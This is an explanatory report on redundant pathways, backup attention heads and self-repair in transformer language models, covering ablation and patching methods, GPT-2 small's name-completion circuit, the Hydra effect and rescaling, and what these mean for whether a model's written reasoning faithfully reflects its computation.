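# Redundant, parallel and self-repairing mechanisms in language models and the faithfulness of written reasoning

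## How a transformer computes an answer and how its parts are tested

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and a chatbot produces its reply by repeating that step. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, a stack of layers in which each layer works on the output of those below it. Researchers often find that one answer has several sources inside the network. When they switch off a part that seemed important, later parts sometimes compensate for much of the loss.

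Redundancy matters beyond engineering because many models write out reasoning before or after an answer, and people read it as a record of how the model reached that answer. The text usually describes a single route to the answer. If the network used two routes, or used one and had another as a backup, it is unclear which one the text should match.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the internal activity behind a correct answer to 36 + 59 by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Some of the activity worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and some of it calculated the sum. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,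 2026) classes this sort of explanation as "lossy, not false". Whether that is fair depends partly on what the lookup and the calculation each did, since the answer may have needed both or either may have been enough.

### From tokens to logits

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through alternating attention and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP layers use large collections of neurons to process the information within each position. An attention layer consists of heads that run side by side. Each head computes how much to draw on every earlier position and copies information from there to the current one. When the model continues "The Colosseum is in", some head has to bring information about the Colosseum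 to the last word, where the model makes its prediction.

Each layer adds its output to a running total, one vector per position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. Write z₀ for the token's initial vector, and aᵢ and mᵢ for what the attention and MLP layers add at step i. After n steps:

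final stream = z₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

To make a prediction, the model divides the final stream by a measure of its size, then takes the dot product of the result with a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each dot product is that token's logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the rescaling factor stays fixed, each logit is also a sum, with one term per layer, and the layers can be split further to give one term per head.

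This additive structure is hard to see in probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. For "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", this is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report a logit difference of 2.57 for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model often used in such tests, which makes "Mary" roughly 13 times as probable as "John".

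### Why a sum makes parallel pathways easy to form

In this report, a component is any part of the network that researchers can switch off or alter on its own, such as a head or a layer. A pathway is a chain of components that carries information from the input toward the answer.

Elhage and colleagues worked out the pathways for simplified transformers that have no MLP layers and no rescaling. Take two attention layers and hold fixed how much each position draws on the others. Each layer then just multiplies its input by a matrix, H₁ or H₂. The first layer turns the stream x into x + H₁x, the second adds H₂ times that, and the result is:

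(1 + H₂)(1 + H₁)x = x + H₁x + H₂x + H₂H₁x

Two layers give four pathways. One skips both layers, two pass through one layer each, and one passes through both. Each further layer doubles the count, and GPT-3 has 96 layers. MLP layers are nonlinear, so the expansion no longer holds exactly in a full model, but the stream is still a sum.

Training adjusts the network to give the correct token a high logit. H₁x, H₂x or both can raise that logit, so two pathways can promote the same token. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, a two-step pathway (Dallas to Texas, Texas to Austin) operated alongside a shortcut. The architecture permits such duplication but doesn't guarantee it, so researchers must measure how much a given model has.

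Computations that run in parallel can also do different parts of a task. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, adds 6 and 8 by solving several smaller sums at once. It computes the remainder of the total after division by 2 (which is 0), by 5 (4), by 10 (4) and so on, and the remainders together identify 14. Goodfire tentatively suggests that the smaller sums help because the model represents remainders for larger divisors imprecisely, so knowing whether a number is odd helps to tell 17 from 16 and 18. If the model represented it precisely, the remainder after division by 100 would be enough for numbers below 100.

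### Ablation, patching and freezing

Researchers test whether a component matters by interfering with it while the model runs. The crudest method is ablation, which replaces the component's output with something uninformative. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation with its output on some other input.

The choice of replacement value matters in ablation. Zero is "an arbitrary value to the model", as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) puts it, since a component's normal output may never be near zero. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to normal operation, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that they remove only information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every input is an English sentence about a landmark, for example, they don't remove the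 information that the text is English. Mean ablation can also set components to values that the network never produces. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats an example of two neurons whose joint values lie on a circle, so their average is at its centre.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these methods on one scale. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on a matching false one. The scale labels these values +1 and −1, and labels their midpoint, 2, as 0, because there the neuron no longer distinguishes the statements. Setting the neuron's raw value to zero puts it at −2 on this scale, twice as far from the midpoint as the false statement. An experimenter who does this to delete the true statement's signal therefore reverses the signal and doubles its strength.

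Activation patching gives researchers more control over which information they test for. They run the model on one prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", and save its internal values. They then run it on a similar prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", replacing one component's value with the one saved from the Louvre run. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would test for information about language instead.

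Patching can also be done in two directions. Noising puts a value from a corrupted prompt into a clean run to see what breaks the behaviour. Denoising puts a value from a clean prompt into a corrupted run to see what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric, as the toy example below shows.

After any of these interventions, the rest of the network reacts. Whether to let it is a separate decision. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define two quantities accordingly. Let Y be the logit of interest, a the component's original value, a′ its replacement, M all the other components and m the values they had in the undisturbed run. Then:

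total effect = Y(A = a′) − Y(A = a)

direct effect = Y(A = a′, M = m) − Y(A = a)

The total effect of removing a component includes the responses of all later components. To measure the direct effect, researchers freeze those later components at their original values, so that only the removed component's own term in the sum changes. The total effect is often smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because removing a component should also damage whatever relies on it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit, but whose removal lowers that logit by only 0.2. The direct effect is −0.5, the total effect is −0.2, and the paper calls the difference of 0.3 self-repair.

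Freezing has to include the rescaling factor. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. An experiment that freezes all later heads and MLP layers but lets this factor change will still show some repair.

### A score that must reach 1

Suppose a model gives an answer whenever the contributions of two components, A and B, add up to at least 1. Under joint necessity, each contributes 0.5, so the answer needs both. Under overdetermination, each contributes 1, so either is enough. Under preemption, A contributes 1 and B contributes nothing, but B would contribute 1 if A were removed. Philosophers of causation have long argued over cases like these.

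| Arrangement | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed | A removed, B frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint necessity (0.5 and 0.5) | 1, answer | 0.5, no answer | 0.5, no answer | 0, no answer | 0.5, no answer |
| Overdetermination (1 and 1) | 2, answer | 1, answer | 1, answer | 0, no answer | 1, answer |
| Preemption (1 and a silent backup) | 1, answer | 1, answer | 1, answer | 0, no answer | 0, no answer |

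When a researcher removes only A, the model still produces the answer and the score is 1 under both overdetermination and preemption. A was an active cause in both cases, one of two under overdetermination and the only one under preemption, but this test alone would suggest that A does not matter. Removing B as well does not distinguish the two cases either, because the answer then disappears in both.

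Freezing B distinguishes overdetermination from preemption. So does the score, if a researcher can read it. Removing A has a total effect of −1 under overdetermination and 0 under preemption, while the direct effect is −1 in both. But the score doesn't always distinguish the two cases. Mueller describes two neurons that drive a third whose response levels off, so the second neuron adds almost nothing once the first is active. The intact score would then be close to 1 under overdetermination too.

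Denoising starts with both A and B off and restores one of them. Under overdetermination, where either component is enough to produce the answer, restoring either one brings the answer back, so denoising finds both components where single removals found neither. Denoising misses both under joint necessity, where the answer needs A and B together, because restoring one alone does not bring the answer back. Single removals detect them in that case, since removing either one breaks the answer.

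The silent backup is the hardest to detect. In the preemption case, removing B from the intact model changes nothing, and neither would removing a component with no role. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish the two. When they removed the three GPT-2 small heads that normally supply "Mary", the logit difference of 2.57 changed by only 0.28 because backup heads compensated.

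Real networks are less clear-cut than the table. Mueller notes that contributions usually add up, so removing any one of them has a visible effect, and in 2024 he knew of no demonstration of strict overdetermination in a large language model. A small total effect also doesn't prove that a backup took over. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds some amount to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 70% of it. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 30% of the original amount, even though no other part has taken on the work. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is a release of opposition that was already present, though they tested only a true-or-false task and the name task in GPT-2 small.

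### Written reasoning and faithfulness

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model typically writes that the hypotenuse is 13, then adds the sides to get 30. Each token the model writes becomes input for the tokens after it, so attention heads can copy the written 13 when the model computes the sum. The text can therefore be part of the computation as well as a description of it. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 could not have been part of the computation, because it came after the answer. A model that writes out its reasoning also always does latent computation, which is processing inside the network that never appears in the text.

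Researchers disagree about what a chain of thought represents. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites the view that it is an "externalized computational state", more like scratch paper than a message to the reader. The paper also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after their answer is settled.

A working definition of faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the answer, but researchers dispute the exact meaning. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to include all causally important factors, while *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) holds that an explanation that omits some factors may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A survey, *Opening the Black Box* (2026), states that one written rationale can capture at most one of many simultaneous pathways. That seems too strong, because a model could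 write that it both looked up a sum and calculated it.

In one test, Barez and colleagues replace a written step with its negation and count the step as irrelevant if the answer stays the same. This is a single removal, so it has the weakness shown in the table. Under overdetermination, where A and B are each enough to produce the answer, they would count each in turn as irrelevant.

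## Backup attention heads in a name-completion task

GPT-2 small almost always ranks "Mary" above "John" as the next word after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found backup heads while tracing how the model does this task. According to Gong and colleagues, it is still the only task with a documented list of backup heads.

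Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A person could solve the task by listing the names (Mary, John, John), crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads form a circuit that does roughly this.

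### How GPT-2 small picks the name

In the first step, two sets of heads detect the repetition at the second "John" in different ways. Duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after it, "went", because an earlier head has already copied information about the preceding "John" to that position. Both sets pass on the position of the first "John", so the circuit has parallel pathways from the start.

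Next, four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the last word, "to". Their output steers later heads away from "John". It contains two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from altered sentences, in which one or both signals were wrong. The results roughly fitted a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

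Each signal counts as +1 when it is correct and −1 when it points to the other name. The name signal counts as 0 when it comes from an unrelated name. When both signals were reversed, the measured logit difference was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it normally favours "Mary".

Three name-mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. They are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9. On average they place 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", and they raise the logit of whatever name they attend to.

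Two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can be useful in ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. Head 10.7 detects that prediction, attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the name task the copied word is correct, so the same mechanism lowers the logit of the right answer.

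### How the backups came to light

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. For each head, they replaced its output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, froze the other heads, and measured the change in the logit difference. They found the three name movers this way. Every other class of head had several members, so they suspected they had missed some name movers. To check, they removed all three known ones at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

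When they repeated the search in the damaged model, heads that had hardly mattered before now had the largest positive effects. They called eight of these heads "backup name movers", choosing ones with no other role in the circuit and an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary.

Of the eight backup heads, four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two attend mainly to "John". Removing the name movers can't affect what heads 9.0 and 9.7 compute, because two of the name movers are also in layer 9, where all heads read the same input, and the third is in a later layer. If the direct contribution of 9.0 and 9.7 grows after the removal, the final rescaling must be the cause.

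Backup heads in later layers can respond when the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues found that when the name movers copy a name, backup heads attend to it less and negative heads attend to it more. Removing the name movers ends both effects, so the backups copy more and the negative heads suppress less. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the signal for copying a name stays in the residual stream when the name movers are gone, and that the backups then act on it. It is unclear exactly what the backups detect, because most of them behaved much as before when McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly promotes "Mary".

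Researchers are also unsure why training produces backup heads. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so rewards robustness. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in models trained without it.

### What changes when the name movers are gone

Gong and colleagues measured the hand-off in 2026. They used a single sentence template, which is probably why their intact logit difference is 2.57 and not 3.56, and zero ablation where the original study used mean ablation. Removing the three name movers had only the small effect mentioned earlier, a drop to 2.29, but much more changed inside the model:

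| | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution of the 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Direct contribution of the 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Direct contribution of the other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The heads' contributions don't add up to the last row because MLP layers and the token's initial vector also contribute.

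The backups' contribution tripled, which accounted for slightly less than half of the compensation. The rest came from heads outside the documented eight, including the negative heads. On balance, these other heads had opposed "Mary" and now supported it. McDougall and colleagues, using their own measurements, attributed 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative heads.

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) indicates how much the negative heads depend on the name movers. Removing the negative heads raised the logit difference by 2.27 in the intact model, but by only 0.44 when the name movers were already gone, because there was less copying left to suppress. This dependence was larger than the one between name movers and backups. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is a release of existing opposition. Their argument therefore fits part of this case, but it fits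 the backups less well, since as a group they already supported "Mary" and then supported it more.

The backups' larger contribution doesn't by itself prove that the model relies on it, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.72, so the backups' increased contribution does account for part of the repair. The drop is smaller than the 1.11 by which that contribution had grown, perhaps because later heads compensated in turn. It is hard to say how much of the repair the backups account for, because freezing eight random heads lowered the logit difference by 0.27, with wide variation between runs, while freezing one set of eight that contained no documented backup lowered it by 1.36. Gong and colleagues warn against treating such drops as shares of the total repair.

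The backups also take over gradually. When Gong and colleagues turned the name movers' outputs down in steps of a quarter, the average drop in performance from removing one backup rose steadily, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. With the name movers fully off, the backups' output vectors were only 15% longer than before, so their tripled contribution must come mostly from a change in the content of those vectors.

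In the intact model, the backup heads already supply a little under a fifth of what they and the name movers together add to "Mary". On average, they place 0.19 of their attention on her name, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Head 10.6, for example, contributes +0.07 in the intact model and +0.21 after the name movers are removed.

Removing the name movers and the backups separately and then together shows that each group masks the other's importance. The logit difference falls by 0.28 without the name movers, by 0.30 without the backups, and by 1.30 without both. Adding up the effects of removing the eleven heads one at a time predicts a fall of 0.67, so the actual fall is 1.9 times as large. Erramilli found the same pattern with mean ablation, where removing both groups lowered the logit difference by 1.87, compared with a predicted 0.81.

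Removing each group separately makes the backups look slightly more important than the name movers, even though the name movers contribute more than four times as much directly. Even removing both groups together doesn't eliminate the behaviour. The average logit difference is still about 1.27, and the model still ranks "Mary" first on 71% of prompts.

### What an account of the ordinary answer should include

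The backup heads make small contributions that can grow, so they differ from both the silent backup and the two full-strength causes in the earlier toy example.

One way to explain why the undisturbed model answered "Mary" is to list what each part added in that run. The list would show the backups as minor contributors at +0.57 and leave out the extra 1.11 they could have supplied, because they didn't supply it in that run. If the explanation must also predict what the model would do if parts of it failed, it has to include this extra capacity. Otherwise, it would wrongly predict that removing the name movers destroys the answer.

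The first reply seems better for explaining a single answer. The backups' extra contribution did not help cause that answer, because it occurs only when the main heads are removed. It is accurate to say that three heads copied the name with some help from others, but false to say that the model would not have said "Mary" without those three. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour from a model needs the stricter account, because deleting the obvious heads may barely affect the behaviour.

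Even the simpler account involves some interaction between the groups. In the undisturbed run, the name movers' output reduces the backups' attention to "Mary", which is partly why the backups contribute so little.

### How a circuit can be faithful but incomplete

Wang and colleagues turned these two demands into tests. Let M be the whole model and C a proposed circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when every head outside C is replaced with its mean output, and F(M) is the intact model's score. A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model:

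|F(M) − F(C)| is small

Faithfulness here has a narrower meaning than it does for written reasoning, since it only compares the circuit's score with the model's. The 26-head circuit has a gap of 0.46 and recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* cautions that these scores can change considerably with the method, for instance when researchers ablate connections between heads instead of whole heads.

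A circuit is complete if it also keeps pace with the model under damage. For every set of heads K inside the circuit:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small

The paper illustrates the difference with a model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough to produce the answer. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful. But it is incomplete, because if K is all of C₁, removing K leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, which then fails, while the model still answers correctly through C₂.

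Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit for GPT-2 small that left out the backup heads and the negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, better than the fuller circuit's 0.46. But removing the name movers leaves the simpler circuit with no heads to copy the name, whereas GPT-2 small itself loses only 5% of its score.

The simpler circuit's good faithfulness score is partly luck, because two errors largely cancel. Removing the negative heads from the 26-head circuit raises its score from 3.10 to 4.07, above the model's own 3.56, and leaving out other heads brings it back down. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (November 2026) reports a related effect on a different task. It describes a 189-head circuit that outperforms the intact model, and heads outside the paper's earlier, smaller circuit lowered performance on balance. A circuit can thus score highly because it omits components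 that work against the answer.

A third test, minimality, checks that a circuit contains no irrelevant heads. Each head must make a difference after some other set of heads has been removed, even if it makes none in the intact circuit, so backup heads can qualify. Methods that rank heads only in the intact model can miss these backups, which may be why a compressed circuit in *Circuit Condensation* (2026) kept all three name movers but dropped three of the eight backups.

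Adding the backups didn't make the original circuit complete either. The circuit has 2²⁶ possible subsets, about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A search that built damaging subsets one head at a time found gaps as large as 3.09, nearly the model's entire score. These subsets mixed heads from several classes in ways the researchers could not interpret. Gong and colleagues later measured only how well a circuit reproduces the model's response to losing the name movers. The circuit was off by 0.47 without the backups and still off by 0.30 with all eight documented backups.

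## Self-repair across layers, models and ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues found behaviour similar to that of the backup heads in a larger model on a different task, which suggests that it is not peculiar to GPT-2 small or the name task. They used a model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is baseball.

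### The Hydra effect

The researchers resample-ablated one layer at a time at the last word of the prompt, averaging over 15 replacement prompts because single ones gave noisy results. Before and after each ablation, they recorded how much each later layer added to the logit of the model's original top answer.

In one example, McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more than in the intact run. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The other attention layers hardly changed, but several later MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit now lowered it less.

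The compensatory effect adds up all these changes:

compensatory effect = sum over later layers of (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it)

Suppose a layer that contributed 2.0 to the logit is removed. A later attention layer's contribution then rises from 0.5 to 1.2, and a later MLP layer's rises from −1.5 to −0.8. Each change is +0.7, so the compensatory effect is 1.4, or 70% of the loss. The study found roughly this much compensation at the middle layers, where it was strongest. At every layer past the 13th, compensation made up for only part of the loss.

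The study's highest figure, 92%, is the share of variance in later layers' changes that compensation explained at layer 23, not the share of the lost logit that the model recovered. It means that the response was very consistent from prompt to prompt. Almost all of the response at that layer came from MLP layers whose usual effect weakened, so the figure provides little evidence that one attention layer can compensate for another. Attention layers contributed more when the researchers removed earlier layers.

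Compensation also needs enough layers after the damage. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports the same dependence for an internal signal in merged models. When the researchers erased the signal at layers 3 to 8, later layers rebuilt it and the output barely changed. Erasing it at layer 20 or 25 had a larger effect. The paper leaves open how much of this recovery known repair mechanisms can explain.

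### Erasure and replacement

McGrath and colleagues use a pair of toy equations to show why a small total effect is ambiguous. A component x copies an input u, and the output y is x plus the response f of a later part:

y = x + f(x, u)

Under erasure, f = −x. Under what they call self-repair, f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise.

Let u be 3. Under erasure, the intact output is 3 − 3 = 0, and setting x to 0 gives 0 + 0 = 0. Under self-repair, the intact output is 3 + 0 = 3, and setting x to 0 gives 0 + 3 = 3. Removing x leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but the model has a second source for the value 3 only under self-repair, as in the earlier toy example with a silent backup. Under erasure, the contribution of x never reached the output.

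Later papers use "self-repair" for both effects, which is convenient for measurement but blurs a difference that matters for written explanations. A later attention layer that can supply "baseball" when an earlier one fails provides a second pathway, which an explanation might have to mention, but there may be no second pathway if an MLP layer merely stops suppressing "baseball".

### How the mechanisms work

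The Hydra study shows that a later attention layer can increase its output, but it doesn't show what the layer responds to. One possibility comes from the name task, where backup heads attend more to the right name once the name movers stop copying it.

In MLP erasure, a later MLP layer reads the residual stream, including whatever an attention layer wrote to promote "baseball", and writes something that partly cancels it. Removing the attention layer therefore also reduces the cancellation.

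Copy suppression, which head 10.7 performs in GPT-2 small, works in a similar way but only for words already in the text. Once an ablation removes the parts of the model that predicted a repeated word, the head no longer suppresses that word.

McDougall and colleagues tested this account of head 10.7. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on ordinary text remained. However, copy suppression can't explain much of the Hydra effect, because it acts on tokens already in the prompt, and "baseball" doesn't appear in the prompt about Honus Wagner.

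The last mechanism, rescaling, involves no later head or neuron. Call the divisor that the model applies to the final stream S in the intact run and S′ after the ablation. For a head in the last layer with nothing downstream, Rushing and Nanda derive:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If the original logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that S/S′ = 1.02, the first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than a third of the head's contribution because it rescales the whole logit, not just the head's share.

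The divisor usually shrinks because a head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing that output makes the stream shorter, and a replacement from unrelated text rarely restores the lost length. Rescaling multiplies all the gaps between logits by the same factor, so it can restore some of the model's confidence in an answer but can't by itself change which answer ranks highest.

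### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts cover a narrow range of language, and removing a whole layer is a large change. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed single heads while models processed text from The Pile, a large and varied training dataset. They tested several sizes of the open Pythia models as well as GPT-2 and Llama-7B, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models. For each head, they looked mainly at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

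Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, including some in the last layer of Pythia-1B. No attention or MLP layer in that model takes the output of a last-layer head as input, so the repair there must come from rescaling.

Self-repair varies a lot around these averages. When the same head was removed, later parts of the model might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, so that removing the head raised the logit of the right word. One head in Pythia-410M had sizeable direct effects, but they had no clear relation to the effects of removing it. Rushing and Nanda reject any rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" and doubt that self-repair has a single explanation.

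They estimate that rescaling restores about 30% of the head's direct effect, though the paper also describes this figure as a share of the repair. These shares can differ. If a head contributes 0.5 and later changes restore 0.3, then 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, which is half of the repair. The researchers also used only the tokens with the largest direct effects, and they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 because the raw percentages were often extreme. They treat the result as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

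In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) give another indication that rescaling matters. In GPT-2 small, the usual shortcut of holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed misestimates a head's direct effect by 49% on average. When they retrained GPT-2 models to work with a constant divisor, the error disappeared, with a small loss of accuracy. Any self-repair in such a model would have to come from its heads and neurons, so studying it would help separate their contribution from that of rescaling.

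Much of the remaining repair comes from a small number of neurons. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda removed a head in layer 30 and looked at the 11,008 neurons of the final MLP layer. On more than 40% of the tokens they examined, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. In the smaller models, most of these top neurons worked by erasure, meaning that they had been lowering the right word's logit and lowered it less after the ablation.

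However, the neurons that contribute most to the repair vary from token to token. In Pythia-160M, the neuron most often among the top ten was there on only 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and their changes largely cancelled out, so the contributions of the top few can add up to more than the whole layer's repair.

### Opposition before any ablation

An ablation only compares a model with and without a component, so it can't distinguish a later part that switches on after the damage from one that was responding all along. Ahmad and colleagues instead turned the signal down gradually in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and in each, one or two neurons, which the paper calls the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict.

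On their scale from +1 (the normal signal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the opposite statement's signal), Ahmad and colleagues propose that a later component's contribution follows a straight line in the core's signal λ:

contribution = own part + γ × λ

If the own part is 0 and γ is −1, the component lowers the right verdict by 1 in the normal run, does nothing when the signal is gone, and raises the right verdict by 1 when the signal is reversed. It opposes the core throughout, so it favours the right verdict once the core points to the wrong one. A backup that switched on only after a failure would produce a flat line followed by a rise.

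The researchers fitted lines to three values of λ and tested them on two values in between, where the typical error was 9% of a component's range. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the core, and 52 of those opposed it. Seven of the ten later heads they could test on the name task followed the same pattern.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch, although a gentle curve would also fit the data. It is weaker evidence that self-repair in general has one cause, because the researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "lie", and these 52 components may not be typical.

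They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two results needn't conflict, because removing a whole head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, while swapping a neuron's value for its value on a similar statement may not.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found opposition between neighbouring layers without intervening on the models. They compared the vectors that these layers write, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average similarity between neighbours was about −0.2. Layers further apart showed no opposition. The pattern was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B and appeared by about a fifth of the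 way through.

They then varied how much of a layer's output the next layer received. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it reversed the next layer's response, which then pointed partly in the direction of the missing output. The researchers suggest that a layer outputs several candidates and the next layer removes those that don't fit. In "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might output "hundred", "thousand" and "million" for one group of digits, and the next layer would remove the wrong ones.

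*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) tested this idea and found little support for it. In the six models with the clearest opposition, 55% to 70% of that opposition would remain if the next layer treated the earlier output like a random direction of the same size. The next layer also damped helpful and harmful parts of the output almost equally. When the researchers planted an artificial mechanism that rejected harmful parts, their test detected it.

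They trace most of the damping to the gates in modern MLP layers, which control how much of what each neuron reads gets through. The usual gate functions dip slightly below zero, so a nearly closed gate can have a value such as −0.2, and the neuron then writes −0.2 times what it read. When a neuron writes in the same direction as it reads, this cancels part of the signal. Between 62% and 83% of gates are closed at any token, so these small cancellations add up.

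Figures for the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B show how a layer's usual response to its input can look like repair. Without the previous layer's output, the next MLP layer writes about 0.21 of that output's size in the same direction. With it, the MLP layer writes 0.34 less, for a net of −0.13. An experimenter who deleted the earlier output would see the MLP layer go from opposing it to supporting it, and about a third of what was lost would seem to come back.

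When Dam and Gopalakrishnan set the leak to zero in one MLP layer, the damping vanished. When they phased out the leak during further training, the other neurons did not rebuild the damping. Models trained from scratch without the leak rebuilt some of it. The study measures vectors inside the stream, not answers, so it doesn't establish how much of the repair in a logit comes from leaks. Leaks also can't explain repair in GPT-2 and Pythia, because their MLP layers have no gates.

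### Why training might produce self-repair

A model in normal use never loses an attention layer, so spare capacity for that event seems to waste parameters. Dropout was the first explanation proposed for backup heads, but it can't be a requirement, because the Chinchilla model self-repairs and was trained without any dropout. Dropout might still strengthen the effect in models trained with it.

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training could have a similar effect by accident, which they call natural dropout. If an update occasionally breaks a component, a network that tolerates the failure will lose less accuracy. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) shows that training can change the amount of repair. As researchers trained GPT-2 small further on the name task, self-repair of head 9.9, one of the name movers, grew steadily and then shifted abruptly. We can't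 tell from this whether accidental failures caused the change.

Iterative inference is a broader idea that each layer reduces the remaining error in a draft answer held in the residual stream, so a later head makes up for a missing one.

Rushing and Nanda offer some evidence for this. When they gave backup heads the stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names too. When they fed a head's own output back into its input, some heads contributed less, as if the output signaled that the task was already done. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that layers in the second half of a model mostly refine the output probabilities, which also fits.

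The same 2025 paper found that layers in the second half of the model have little influence on what later layers compute. This finding fits iterative inference less well, because iterative inference needs later layers to respond to what earlier ones have done. Rushing and Nanda also observed informally that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, don't seem to have replacements. Iterative inference may describe some tasks, such as copying a name, but not others.

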